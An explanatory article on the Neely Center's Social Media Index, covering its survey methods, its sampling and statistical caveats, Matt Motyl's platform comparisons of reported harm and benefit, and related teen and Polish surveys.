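# The Neely Center's surveys of harm on online platforms and Matt Motyl's analyses of them

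## What do the surveys ask, and whom do they ask?

The Neely Social Media Index is a repeated survey of US adults about their good and bad experiences on social media and other online services, including email and text messaging. The Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making, at the University of Southern California's Marshall School of Business, began the survey in March 2023 and had completed six rounds, or waves, by January 2025. Respondents first say which services they have used in the past four weeks. They then answer the same short set of questions about each one, so readers can compare services such as Facebook, Reddit and WhatsApp on the same scale.

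### Who runs the index, and why

An endowment from Jerry Neely, a trustee of the university, and his wife Nancy established the Neely Center, which works on social media, artificial intelligence, and virtual and mixed reality. Nathanael Fast directs the center, and Ravi Iyer, its managing director, led the index project.

Most of the published analyses, though, come from Matt Motyl, a social psychologist and senior advisor to the center. According to KGI's *Matt Motyl*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute profile, he was a senior staff researcher on the Civic Integrity team at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in the run-up to the 2020 US presidential election, and later did COVID-19 research in the company's Social Responsibility unit. Tech Policy Press' *Matt Motyl*, an author page, also lists a past professorship and a fellowship at the Integrity Institute, an organization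 of people who have worked on platform safety. According to KGI's *Ravi Iyer*, Iyer also spent many years at Meta, leading data science, research and product teams, so two of the people behind the index once worked for a company whose products it rates.

The center launched the index in July 2023, according to USC Marshall's *Neely Center continues its leading ethical voice*. Its partner was the Psychology of Technology Research Network. Motyl's later reports credit the Psychology of Technology Institute, whose newsletter, Designing Tomorrow, has published nearly all the analyses. The Marshall School and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, a US philanthropy, provided seed money. In January 2026 the Neely Center's *Neely Ethics and Tech Update* announced $4 million over five years from the same two backers. The grant covers the social media and AI indices, as well as design codes for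 AI tools, a youth advisory panel and fellowships.

According to USC Marshall's launch statement, *Neely Center Introduces First-of-its-Kind Social Media Index*, technology companies routinely survey their own users but keep the results to themselves, so outsiders can hardly compare platforms or follow one over time. More immediately, Iyer worried that companies were cutting trust and safety staff, the people who deal with abuse on a platform, and hoped the index would "signal when such cuts are impacting the users they serve".

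Platforms tend to describe harm as violating content, meaning posts that break their written rules. Designing Tomorrow's *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"* objects that human behavior does not divide neatly into violating and not violating. A post can break no rules and still frighten or humiliate its reader, and a count of removed posts will miss that harm.

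### The company surveys that came before

Meta had already run into this difficulty in its own research. In slides from Instagram (2024), made in 2021 and made public as a court exhibit in January 2024, researchers refer to an internal survey called TRIPS, in which users reported bad experiences. For each kind of experience, users could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. The researchers wrote that TRIPS "focuses on policy-violating experiences". They wanted something broader, so they built a second survey covering 22 issues, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to excessive advertising and difficulty posting a picture. Each respondent saw five of the 22, chosen at random. Anyone who reported at least one in the past week then got follow-up questions about a single issue: how often it had happened, where in the app, and who was responsible.

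Facebook had also asked about harm to society. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), including Iyer, cite a 2020 internal analysis based on users' answers to whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". They call a question about one specific post an item-level survey, and a question about someone's experience of the whole platform a user-level survey. The Neely questions are user-level, though one of them uses Facebook's phrase.

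It is less clear how directly the index descends from TRIPS. The introductory note to Motyl's six-wave report, *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* (2025), says that the project "builds on industry precedent" but names no survey. The two are clearly similar, since both ask a sample of users about recent bad experiences and report the share who say yes. The Neely Center's main change was to ask the same national sample identical questions about every service, whoever owns it. It also let respondents decide what counted as harm, without reference to any company's rules, and added questions about good experiences.

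The Neely surveys cover a four-week period, while Meta's covered one week. A longer period gives more people something to report, so Neely percentages can't be compared directly with TRIPS percentages. A broad question also can't separate bullying from spam the way a list of 22 issues can.

### The panel

The respondents come from the Understanding America Study, a survey panel that the University of Southern California set up in 2014. The panel has roughly 15,000 adults, who take surveys once or twice a month in English or Spanish (Saw and Kapteyn, 2025, *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context as predictors*).

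Recruiters draw a random sample of zip codes and then a random sample of addresses within them, according to *Behind closed doors*, a pandemic study on the same panel. Every sampled household therefore has a known chance of selection, and nobody joins by clicking on an advertisement. Recruiters first mail a postcard, then a short questionnaire with $5 enclosed and a promise of $15 for its return. People who agree to stay on earn $20 for each half hour of questions, and those without internet access receive a tablet and a connection. Recruiting this way matters more than usual for a study of life online, because volunteers who find surveys on the web are likely to spend more time there than other people do.

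*UAS 610*, Nikolova's codebook for a 2024 science and technology survey of the panel, describes the general procedure for weighting responses. Base weights correct for members' unequal chances of being in the sample. A further adjustment matches the respondents to the adult population on gender, race and ethnicity, age, education and region, using the six most recent monthly rounds of the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. If a group makes up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each of its members counts roughly double. A few panel members who joined through special projects get a weight of zero, which excludes them from the weighted results.

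Weights of this kind cannot correct every bias. Of the members who joined in 2014, 13% left in the first year, another 8% in the second and 5% in the third, and losses have been higher among later recruits. In the two studies that Saw and Kapteyn examined, conscientious people were the most reliable respondents, while more neurotic people skipped somewhat more surveys. People prone to anxiety may also be quicker to call an online experience upsetting. If so, the index would slightly understate bad experiences, and adjusting for age or education would not reveal it. But the effects of traits other than conscientiousness were small, and several weakened or disappeared when Saw and Kapteyn restricted one of the samples to people over 50.

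### The waves and the services

The first wave ran from March 2 to May 7, 2023, and the Neely Center's *Social Media Index* gives its sample as 1,965 people. The launch statement promised new data every month. After the second wave, in August and September 2023, Designing Tomorrow's *How Have Social Media Experiences Changed from March-September 2023* announced a move to quarterly waves with more respondents, because almost every change so far had been too small to tell from noise. In practice, there was about one wave every four months through the sixth, which ran from October 14, 2024 to January 4, 2025.

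The index's public survey data on adults appear to end in the first days of 2025. Motyl's report of April 2025 is the newest analysis of the index listed in Designing Tomorrow's *USC Marshall Neely Ethics & Technology Indices*, though that list may be out of date. The center's January 2026 newsletter mentions renewed funding and a partnership with Stanford and New York University to measure outcomes for young people, but it reports no new results for adults.

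Sixteen services run through Motyl's comparison of the six waves:

- Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit
- LinkedIn, Pinterest, Nextdoor (a network for neighbors) and Discord (a chat service)
- FaceTime, email, text messaging and online gaming, the last of these a whole category of products

The center also asked about three newer platforms, Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky. It dropped Mastodon, which fewer than 1% of adults used. Threads and Bluesky had too few users for the main comparison.

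Respondents answer the experience questions only for services they used in the past 28 days. The results are therefore user rates, meaning shares of a service's own recent users, so very large and niche services can be compared fairly. If 10% of adults use a service and 30% of those users report a bad experience, the user rate is 30%, but only 3% of all adults reported a bad experience there. Motyl sometimes uses the whole population as the base instead. For example, Designing Tomorrow's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* gives the share of all adults who had a negative experience on at least one platform.

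Because of the screening, a person who found a platform so unpleasant that they quit two months ago no longer counts as a user, so a platform can look better if it drives away its unhappiest users. User rates also don't adjust for time spent on the platform. Somebody who scrolls for three hours a day has far more chances to encounter something upsetting than somebody who visits once a week.

### The four questions

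Each question begins with the past 28 days, or four weeks, and names the service. Motyl gives the wording as follows.

| What it measures | Core wording ("have you …") | Examples offered to the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative personal experience | "personally witnessed or experienced something that affected you negatively" | None |
| Content bad for the world | "witnessed or experienced content that you would consider bad for the world" | Misleading, hateful or needlessly divisive content |
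| Meaningful connection | "experienced a meaningful connection with others" | Emotional support, bonding over shared experiences |
| Learning | "learned something that was useful or that helped you understand something important" | None |

The two questions about bad experiences measure different things. A user may be unbothered by a false claim about vaccines but still think it is bad for the world, while a cruel remark from a former friend may hurt badly without mattering to society. Respondents can answer yes to either question about something they only witnessed. They also judge for themselves what is misleading or divisive, so two people with opposite politics can both answer yes while objecting to each other's posts. The answers are therefore evidence of how people experience a service, not a count of the falsehoods or abuse on it.

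The questions also don't measure how many harmful posts a user saw. Someone who saw one upsetting post in four weeks gives the same answer as someone who saw fifty, so a platform could halve the harmful material in its feeds with little change in the share of users who answer yes, if most users still came across some.

Follow-up questions recover part of the missing detail. In *What on social media is bad for the world?*, in Designing Tomorrow, Motyl looks at how people describe the content they had in mind and what effects they expect it to have, such as an increased risk of violence. Answers about topic can change how a result should be interpreted. For instance, respondents who report negative experiences on Nextdoor mostly mention crime, and a neighbor's warning about a burglary is a different problem from harassment.

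Other researchers can check and extend this work. The Neely Center says the data are free to use, and the Understanding America Study releases survey data on its website to people who register and accept its terms of use. Each panel member keeps the same identifying number across all surveys, so researchers can link a person's experiences on TikTok to their earlier answers about health, income or well-being. Researchers at Yale's Justice Collaboratory have already used the index, in Designing Tomorrow's *The Fear Factor*, to study online discussion of crime and safety.

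### Sampling error and small services

Chance error is modest for the sample as a whole. A simple random sample of 1,965 people gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points either way on a figure near 50%. The margin for a change between two such samples is about 3.1 points, and Designing Tomorrow used 3.3 points for changes in the share of adults using each service from the first wave to the second.

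Rates among a service's users are based on far fewer people. In a hypothetical case where 300 respondents use a service and 33% of them report a bad experience, the margin of error before weighting is 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 300), or about 5.3 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 38%. Counting some respondents more heavily than others makes a sample behave like a smaller one. If the weights raised the variance by half, the margin would grow to 6.5 points.

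A sample could realistically include 300 users of one platform. Reddit reached 15.5% of adults in the last wave, which would be about 305 people in a sample the size of the first wave's. With 100 users, the same calculation gives a margin of error of 9 points. Bluesky reached 1.4% of adults, so such a sample would include fewer than 30 of its users, too few to say much reliably about their experiences.

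Rankings are less reliable than single figures because both of the rates being compared are uncertain. If two services each have 300 surveyed users and rates around 30%, a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance, but one service would still rank above the other in a table. Motyl's margins of error show how much sample size matters. For the change between the first and last waves in the share of users who learned something useful, the margin was 4.0 points for Instagram and 8.1 for Nextdoor. Nextdoor's share rose by 7.9 points over nearly two years, so the change was not statistically significant.

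## On which platforms do adults report the most harm, and has that changed?

X and Facebook have the highest rates of reported harm among the 16 services that the index compares. In the sixth wave, which ended in January 2025, 33% of X's users and 25% of Facebook's said they had seen content that was bad for the world in the past four weeks, according to Motyl. X and Facebook also had the highest rates of negative personal experiences, followed by Nextdoor, while Pinterest had the lowest. Users of Discord and Pinterest were the least likely to report seeing content that was bad for the world, and users of FaceTime, LinkedIn, online gaming, Snapchat and WhatsApp were only slightly more likely to do so.

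Most of this ranking was already in place in the first wave. In spring 2023, the Neely Center found that 31.3% of X users and 27.7% of Facebook users reported seeing content they considered bad for the world, compared with about 2% on FaceTime and LinkedIn. Nextdoor had the highest rate of personal harm at 26.1%, ahead of X at 21.2%. Motyl writes that X has had the highest rate of negative experiences in every wave since, though the Yale researchers who used the index cite a wave with Nextdoor at 22.7% and X at 20.6%. That gap is well within sampling error.

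Good experiences follow a different pattern from harm. In the sixth wave, 50.9% of YouTube's users said they had learned something useful or important there, and Reddit was in a statistical tie with it. More than half the users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging reported a meaningful connection with someone, while Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, X and YouTube shared the lowest rates. Pinterest's low rates of harm and connection may have the same cause. Motyl points out that the service doesn't prioritize communication between users, which gives them few chances to bond or quarrel. But WhatsApp's users often report connection and rarely report harm, so contact between people can't be the only cause of harm.

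Some of the differences between platforms also reflect who uses them. In *Has social media become more (or less) informative in the last year?* (2024), Motyl notes that more educated, older and wealthier adults were more likely to report learning something online. A platform with many such users would score well on learning even if its content were no more informative than that of other platforms.

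A Pew Research Center survey gives a similar impression of X. In late February 2025, 37% of the X users it surveyed called their recent experiences there mostly positive.

### Changes over one year and two

Motyl's one-year report in Designing Tomorrow compared the first wave with one from the winter of 2023–24 and found that reports of personal harm had fallen significantly on four services. A year later, with data from all six waves, only one of those declines was still significant.

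| Service | Personal harm after one year | Personal harm over all six waves |
|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor | Down 37%, significant | Down, significant |
| Reddit | Down 36%, significant | Down, within the margin of error |
| TikTok | Down 34%, significant | Down, "marginally significant" |
| Facebook | Down 21%, significant | Roughly flat |
| Instagram | Slightly up, not significant | Up, within the margin of error |

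The percentages in the middle column are relative changes. Nextdoor's rate began at 26.1%, so a 37% fall would take it to about 16.4%, a drop of 9.7 percentage points. On a service with little harm, a large relative change can be a very small absolute one. LinkedIn started at 1.6%, so an increase of just 1.6 percentage points would double its rate. The six-wave report also prints its changes in experience with a percent sign, but these are percentage points. For example, Facebook's 2.3% fall in content bad for the world took it from 27.7% to about 25%.

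Reports of content bad for the world also fell significantly in the first year, but only on email and Facebook, as Motyl reported in Designing Tomorrow. After two years, there was no significant change in either direction on any of the 16 services. The largest fall was 3.1 points, on TikTok, and the largest rise was 3.5 points, on Nextdoor.

The timing of the surveys may explain part of this. Motyl collected much of the one-year data around the holidays and before the 2024 primaries, and he expected political experiences, both good and bad, to become more common as the presidential election approached. The sixth wave began three weeks before that election and continued for two months after it. If politics upset people more in that period, it could have offset an improvement from the previous winter without any platform getting worse.

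Some changes may also be due to chance. With sixteen services and four questions, there are 64 comparisons between any two waves. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of them (64 × 0.05 = 3.2) would look significant even if nothing had changed. The six-month report in Designing Tomorrow had two significant changes in user experience, which is no more than chance would produce: more meaningful connection on FaceTime and less content bad for the world on Instagram. Instagram's improvement didn't last, and by the sixth wave the platform had dropped several places in the rankings for both kinds of harm.

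The two-year results for harm fit the same description. Motyl found one significant change in 32 comparisons, and chance alone would produce 1.6 on average. The Bonferroni correction, a common way to account for multiple comparisons, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.16%. If Nextdoor's margin of error for harm was about 8 points, as it was for learning, its rate would have to fall by about 13 points to pass this stricter test, but the one-year fall was about 10. The correction is conservative, so Nextdoor may well have improved, but the evidence is weaker than the word "significant" suggests.

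Nextdoor's decline may also be partly regression to the mean. It had the highest rate of 16 services in the first wave, and the highest rate in a noisy survey is probably too high by chance, so it would tend to fall in later waves even if users' experiences hadn't changed. The one-year and two-year comparisons both start from that first wave, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

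The one-year falls are harder to dismiss as a group than individually, because four of the 16 comparisons were significant and chance alone would produce an average of 0.8. But the same people answer about several services, so a quiet month in the news could lower many rates together, and the four falls may reflect a single change.

Motyl's evidence of improvement is stronger for good experiences than for bad ones. The share of users reporting meaningful connection rose significantly on five of the 16 services over two years, by 11.6 percentage points on WhatsApp, 6.7 on FaceTime, 6.2 on Snapchat and 4.5 on both Instagram and text messaging. Motyl had suspected that the holidays explained the increase, but the rates stayed high through May 2024. The share of Reddit users who reported learning something rose by 19.6 points, with gains in every wave, so the increase is very unlikely to be noise.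 The trend on X was much less steady. The Neely Center reported that X had fallen from 7th to 13th place for learning by May 2024, but Motyl's next report showed a 9.1-point increase, perhaps because people went there for election news.

As support for the first-year fall in personal harm, Motyl cited the American Psychiatric Association's *New Poll* (2024), in which 36% of Americans said social media had hurt society at large, down from 44% in 2022. But opinions about social media in general may not follow what people experience on any one service. They can also differ greatly depending on the question. *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think social media is harming their democracy.

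### Could panelists be learning to answer "no"?

Answering "yes" to one of the harm questions leads to more questions. People who take the survey repeatedly might notice this and start answering "no" to finish sooner, which would lower reported harm even if actual harm stayed the same. Motyl raised this possibility in the one-year report and called it highly unlikely, for three reasons.

He first pointed out that harm had not fallen everywhere. This supports his case less than it seems to, because only people who had once said "yes" would have seen the extra questions. The habit should therefore show up mainly on services with high rates, which included Nextdoor and Facebook. X is better evidence for him, because its rate was high and didn't fall.

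Motyl also found that people who reported harm in one wave were more likely to report it in others, with a correlation of about 0.35. This shows that the same people tend to report more harm than others, but it doesn't rule out that everyone became a little less willing to report it over time. If that happened, the more troubled panelists would still say "yes" more often than the rest.

His remaining argument was that the declines occurred mainly on a couple of platforms that had launched major initiatives on content moderation and political content. This assumes the initiatives worked, and whether they did is a separate dispute about product decisions.

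Two other facts support Motyl better than his own replies do. First, respondents who reported good experiences also got follow-up questions, including a request to describe something useful they had learned, so anyone avoiding extra work had the same reason to deny learning or connection. Yet the rates of both rose. Second, if respondents were learning to say "no", they should have done so more often with practice, but Facebook's rate of personal harm was roughly back at its starting level by the sixth wave. Comparing new panel members with veterans in the same wave would test directly whether respondents learn to say "no".

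### What the bad experiences were about

Respondents who reported a negative personal experience could link it to politics, medicine, crime, local news, personal finance or something else. Politics was the most common choice in the one-year report, with 14.5% of all US adults linking a negative online experience to it. "Something else" came second, and many who chose it described mean remarks or suspected scams. X had the highest rates for politics and for medical or health information, and Nextdoor had the highest for crime and local news.

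The written answers followed the news closely. In the first wave, people mentioned a mass shooting at a Nashville school and a racially charged argument over a women's college basketball final. A year later, they mentioned the war in Gaza instead. Motyl takes this as a sign that the open-ended questions work. It also means that people will probably report more harm on social media in months when the news is bad, whatever the platforms do.

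Most of the effects people described were fairly mild. More than one adult in six had felt annoyed by a negative experience, and more than one in ten had felt angry, worried or less trusting of other people. All of these shares fell slightly over the first year, with annoyance falling the most. X was the only platform where more users reported anger and lost trust than before.

Answers about content that users considered bad for the world are harder to use. Motyl's March 2024 post gives the same four percentages for the topics of such content and for its expected effects, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The post also reports that X's users had become more likely to think the content they saw there would increase the risk of violence. This was the only significant increase for any effect on any platform, and chance alone could easily produce one across 20 platforms and at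 least four effects.

### Crime on Nextdoor

Motyl read what Nextdoor's users wrote and concluded that they were upset by repeatedly learning about crimes near their homes and workplaces, more than by the platform itself. If he is right, Nextdoor's high rate partly reflects how much local news it carries.

Researchers at Yale's Justice Collaboratory also read the written answers about Nextdoor, and their Tech Policy Press article, *The Fear Factor*, complicates his account. Crime was a common theme in both good and bad experiences. Some people were grateful to hear what was happening nearby. Those with bad experiences objected less to the crime posts than to the comments beneath them, where neighbors blamed victims, called each other names or racially profiled people. One respondent found comment sections in general "atrocious" and local ones worse. Hostile talk about homeless people was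 another frequent complaint.

So two respondents who tick "crime" may mean different things, such as reading about a burglary or seeing neighbors attack each other in the comments about it. A platform can do little about the burglary, but it can slow down or close the argument.

The Yale team also examined 1,000 Nextdoor posts about crime and safety, along with their 7,717 comments, which the company provided. Team members labeled a small set by hand and used ChatGPT for the rest. About half the posts concerned theft or other property crime. Another quarter mentioned no specific crime, only behavior that the writer found suspicious. Such posts can alarm a neighborhood when no offense has been reported, which further weakens the idea that Nextdoor simply passes on bad news. However, Nextdoor chose the sample, and *The Fear Factor* doesn't explain how.

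Later research at the University of Colorado Boulder, using a 2023 poll of 1,806 adults, found that frequent Nextdoor users worried more about crime and were more open to harsh policing, according to Axios' *Nextdoor fuels crime fears in neighborhoods, study finds* (2026). Despite that headline, the poll couldn't show whether Nextdoor made people fearful or fearful people signed up for Nextdoor, as the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) acknowledges.

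### A high rate or a large number of people?

User rates don't show how many people each service affects. Suppose Facebook reaches 60% of adults, a little below its level in the first wave, and X reaches 15%. Among 1,000 adults:

- Facebook has 600 users, and 25% of them, or 150 people, see content bad for the world there.
- X has 150 users, and 33% of them, or about 50 people, see such content there.

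X has a higher rate of reported harm than Facebook, but Facebook affects three times as many people. This conclusion hardly depends on X's exact size, because X would have to reach about 45% of adults to match Facebook's figure of 150, and it was not among the eight most widely used services.

The share of users reporting harm and the number of people affected can also change differently over time. X lost more than a quarter of its adult users over the two years, while the share who reported seeing content that was bad for the world rose from 31.3% to 33%. Together, these figures imply that at least a fifth fewer adults saw such content on X at the end of the period than at the start. Reddit's audience grew by 39.6%, so its harm rates would have had to fall by 28% to keep the number of people affected the same.

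This calculation needs to count users as the index does. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 26% of adults use Reddit, compared with 15.5% in the index, but Pew's question isn't limited to the past four weeks, as the index's is. Multiplying a Neely rate by Pew's larger audience would overstate the number of people affected, because the rate covers only people who had visited in the past month.

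The better measure depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a service for a relative would want the rate. A regulator with limited staff might look first at the number of people affected, and so at Facebook, where that number is highest.

### When users leave

A platform's rate can also change because its users change, most obviously on X, which lost so many. Suppose 31 of 100 users report content bad for the world, and 25 of the 100 then leave, but nobody's experience changes. If half of those who left had reported harm, about 25% of the remaining users would report it, and X would seem to have improved. If only a quarter of them had, about 33% of the remaining users would report it, which is the rate Motyl found.

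The small rise on X could therefore have different explanations, depending on who left. If the unhappiest users left, conditions for the rest must have worsened considerably to keep the rate so high. But conditions may not have changed at all if those who left were casual users who had seen little to object to.

Some evidence suggests that the people who left differed from those who stayed. X's audience became more conservative between 2023 and 2025, according to Motyl's analysis as summarized by the Neely Center. *To quit or not to quit Twitter?* (Mak, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a national panel study, found that responses to Elon Musk's takeover were related to partisanship, even after controlling for gender and race. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025) compares two large national election surveys and describes a wider trend in which much of the public is withdrawing from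 social media while politically polarized users remain the most active. That trend fits the second history better, but it concerns social media as a whole, so it can't establish what happened on X.

Researchers could use the Neely data to get closer to an answer by checking what people who left X reported in the last survey wave in which they used it, and by following those who stayed as a separate group. The published comparisons of platform rates don't include either analysis.

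Differences between audiences also limit what Motyl's work on mental health can show. In Designing Tomorrow, he compared well-being, depression, anxiety and stress among users of different platforms in October 2023, and he and the psychologist Juliana Schroeder examined loneliness and social connectedness in February 2024. These comparisons can't show that a platform makes its users lonely or anxious. Lonely people may go online for company, and the results for a service popular with young adults will reflect any problems they already have. Many people also use several services, so one person's low mood affects the results for all of them. Adjusting for differences between users can change the result. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2023) describes a study in which using many platforms was not a significant risk to well-being once the researchers accounted for possible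 pre-existing differences between heavy adopters and other people. The kind of use seems to matter too. Among 1,632 young adults in a British study described by King's College London, loneliness was associated with gaming, web browsing and total time online, but not with using Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The World Happiness Report (2026) cites Latin American data in which platforms built for social connection are associated with greater happiness, while those built around algorithmic feeds tend to be associated with less. These are also correlations, and happier people may have more friends to message.

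## What do the surveys of teenagers, Polish adults and other technologies add?

The adult index has a single broad question about personal harm, so a "yes" can mean a threat, a scam or a rude remark. For a study published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2026, researchers asked US teenagers about specific harms instead. Teenagers reported the most unwanted contact on Snapchat, the most harmful content on Instagram and the most lost sleep on TikTok.

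Researchers at Stanford University led the study, with colleagues from New York University and the University of Southern California. Iyer and Fast are co-authors, but Motyl is not. USC's *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (2026) gives the sample as 472 teenagers aged 13 to 17, while the preprint, *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (2026), by Lee, Lim and colleagues, gives it as 482. The percentages below come from the preprint, and the published figures may differ slightly.

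### From Meta's survey to 20 platforms

Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) write in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* that the project builds on an internal Meta survey of teenagers' bad experiences, which stayed private until the whistleblower Arturo Bejar revealed it in 2023. They probably mean the Instagram survey of 22 issues.

That survey covered only Instagram, so Meta's researchers couldn't tell from it whether the app was worse than Snapchat or school. Lee and colleagues asked the same teenagers about harm on 20 platforms, including email, FaceTime and text messaging, and about harm offline. They ran the survey from February to December 2025 through the Understanding America Study, and kept the index's four-week period. Their list of harms includes harassment, sexual solicitation, violent images, content that encourages self-harm, and disrupted sleep.

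Coauthors Jonathan Haidt and Jeff Hancock disagree about what social media does to teenagers. Haidt, a social psychologist, thinks it is one of the two main causes of a mental health crisis and would keep it from anyone under 16. Hancock, who works on the project from Stanford, thinks it is one of many factors and can also do good. Both can accept the survey results, because the survey counts bad experiences and doesn't test whether they cause depression or anxiety.

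### Contact, content and sleep

Iyer sorts the harms into unwanted contact, unwanted content, and use that teenagers regret or find excessive. Snapchat had the most unwanted contact and sexual advances. Instagram tended to have more unwanted sexual images, more violent or disturbing images and more posts that made teenagers feel worse about themselves.

According to Lee and colleagues, 51.7% of the teenagers said that technology had disrupted their sleep, but the share of users who blamed each technology varied widely. It was 42.8% for TikTok and 28.3% for Instagram, compared with 11.3% for text messaging and 0.6% for email. All four run on the same phone, so having a phone in the bedroom can't be the whole explanation. But teenagers may spend more of the evening on TikTok than on email, and these figures don't adjust for time spent.

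In the preprint, girls were more likely than boys to have felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts or messages (29.1% compared with 15.5%). Parents' income and education had no significant association with online harm, and neither did parental controls. Controls may still help, because a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit, and some parents may have installed them after their child had a bad experience.

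### Online and in person

Content harms were much more common online than offline. The preprint reports that 13.5% of teenagers had seen unwanted sexual images online and 2.0% offline. For violent images, the shares were 10.5% and 1.6%. These gaps exist partly because teenagers see most images on a screen. The comparison is more informative for encouragement to self-harm, which can also come from a friend in conversation. That gap was smaller, at 9.6% online and 5.1% offline.

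Bullying followed a different pattern. Fast said that more teenagers reported being bullied in person than on any platform, while Dolan (2026), in *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram and TikTok*, writes that bullying occurred at similar rates in person and online. Both statements would be true if, for example, 15% of teenagers were bullied in person and 15% were bullied somewhere online, but no more than 8% were bullied on any single platform. Fast's comparison therefore doesn't show that bullying happens mainly offline.

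### How many users does each platform have in the sample?

A sample of 472 teenagers contains fewer users of any one platform, and a larger survey gives a rough idea of how many. *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026) reports on 1,458 teenagers whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in September and October 2025. Of these, 996 used TikTok, 908 used Instagram and 772 used Snapchat. At the same rates, 472 teenagers would include about 320 TikTok users, 290 Instagram users and 250 Snapchat users.

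Those numbers are large enough to support the sleep result. TikTok and Instagram differ by 14.5 points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 7.5 points before weighting, or about 9 if weighting raised the variance by half.

Platforms are harder to rank on rarer harms. The 13.5% who saw unwanted sexual images online amount to about 65 teenagers, spread over 20 platforms. If 8% of Instagram's users and 5% of TikTok's had seen such images there, that would be roughly 23 teenagers and 16, and the 3-point gap would be within its margin of error of about 4 points. A platform that only one teenager in ten uses would have about 47 users in the sample, and a harm rate of 10% among them would have a margin of error of nearly 9 points. So the study supports broad contrasts, such as TikTok against email, better than a full ranking of 20 platforms for each harm.

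### Pew's results for the same age group

Pew's teenagers answered different questions, but the results overlap enough for a partial check.

| Share of each platform's teenage users in Pew's survey | TikTok | Instagram | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say it has hurt how much they sleep | 37% | 24% | 26% |
| Have ever experienced name-calling, rumors or physical threats there | 18% | 19% | 27% |
| Say what they see there makes them feel worse about themselves, or equally better and worse | 29% | 28% | 25% |
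| Message people there daily | 24% | 34% | 57% |
| Say it has helped their friendships | 24% | 36% | 44% |

Both surveys found more reported harm to sleep from TikTok than from Instagram, by 13 points in Pew's data and 14.5 in the preprint. The gaps are similar even though Pew asked whether the app had hurt teenagers' sleep in general rather than over the past four weeks. Pew's result is more precise, with margins of error between 4.0 and 4.5 points for the users of each platform.

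Pew also supports the finding on Snapchat, though less directly, because its harassment question covers a teenager's whole time on the platform and doesn't mention sexual advances or contact from strangers. The messaging figures show that Snapchat's users message each other far more, which may partly explain its higher rate. More messaging gives them more chances to be insulted, and also to keep up a friendship.

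Pew's survey doesn't suggest that Instagram is worse than TikTok for self-esteem. Only 3% of each platform's users said that what they saw there made them feel worse about themselves. The preprint's figure for girls is much higher, at 29.1%, but Pew asked for an overall judgment. A girl who felt worse after one post in the past month would count in the preprint, and she might tell Pew that Instagram makes no difference to her or has mixed effects. Including the mixed answers raises Pew's figures to 28% for Instagram and 29% for TikTok.

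The same difference in wording explains how about seven in ten teenagers could call their experience on each platform mostly positive, and just 3% mostly negative, while many reported specific harms. The results also depend on who answers. Among parents of TikTok users, 44% said their child spent too much time on the app, but only 28% of teenage users said so themselves. Pew also needed parents' permission to survey their children, and 449 of the 2,067 eligible parents didn't give it. If those parents were the most worried, the survey may have missed some of the teenagers with the strictest phone rules or the worst experiences with phones.

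### Polish adults

In spring 2024, Motyl and researchers at SWPS University translated the adult index's questions and gave them to 3,193 adults in Poland, as Motyl reports in the Integrity Institute's *How Do Polish Adults Use and Experience Social Media?*. X had the highest rate of negative personal experiences, at 19.5% of its users, followed by Facebook at 17.3% and TikTok at 15.5%. Pinterest, LinkedIn and WhatsApp were all below 3%. X and Facebook users were also the most likely to report seeing content they considered bad for the world, at 25% and 22%.

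This ranking is close to the American one, with the same two platforms near the top and Pinterest and LinkedIn near the bottom. YouTube again came first for learning. Nextdoor, which has had one of the highest rates of harm in the United States, is missing because fewer than 1% of Poles used it.

The match between the two countries' rankings makes it unlikely that the US ranking comes from something specific to American politics, the English wording or the Understanding America Study. It can't show that the platforms' design causes the harm, because X and Facebook are much the same products in both countries but people may also use them for the same purposes. Politics was involved in nearly two-thirds of the negative experiences on X and 46% of those on Facebook, and Motyl collected the answers during a Polish election period. A platform where people go to argue about politics could score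 badly in any country, whatever its design.

The order of the top two, X and Facebook, is also uncertain. If 15% of the Polish sample (about 480 people) used X, the 2.2-point gap between them would have a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

The two countries differ much more in how often people report good experiences. In Poland, 24% of YouTube users said they had learned something useful or important, compared with about half of American users. For WhatsApp, 13% of Polish users reported a meaningful connection, compared with more than half in the United States. Motyl suggests cultural differences, translation and differing interpretations of the questions as possible reasons. For example, the phrase "meaningful connection" may set a higher bar in Polish. A general Polish reluctance to answer "yes" is a poor explanation, because it should have lowered the harm rates just as sharply, and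 X's harm rate in Poland (19.5%) is close to the rate in the first US wave (21.2%). Until researchers test the translation, differences between the two countries' rates are weak evidence about the platforms.

Sampling is another reason for caution. The Polish respondents came from Ariadna, a commercial panel that recruits people from websites, and Motyl matched them to the population only by gender and age. Unlike the American panel, Ariadna's probably has too many heavy internet users, which could raise the Polish harm rates.

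The survey also cannot show whether European regulation works. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, lets regulators fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, but it took full effect only in February 2024, just before the survey. Motyl presented the Polish figures as a baseline. Researchers would need later waves from Poland to judge the law, and preferably data from a similar country outside the union too.

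### Chatbots

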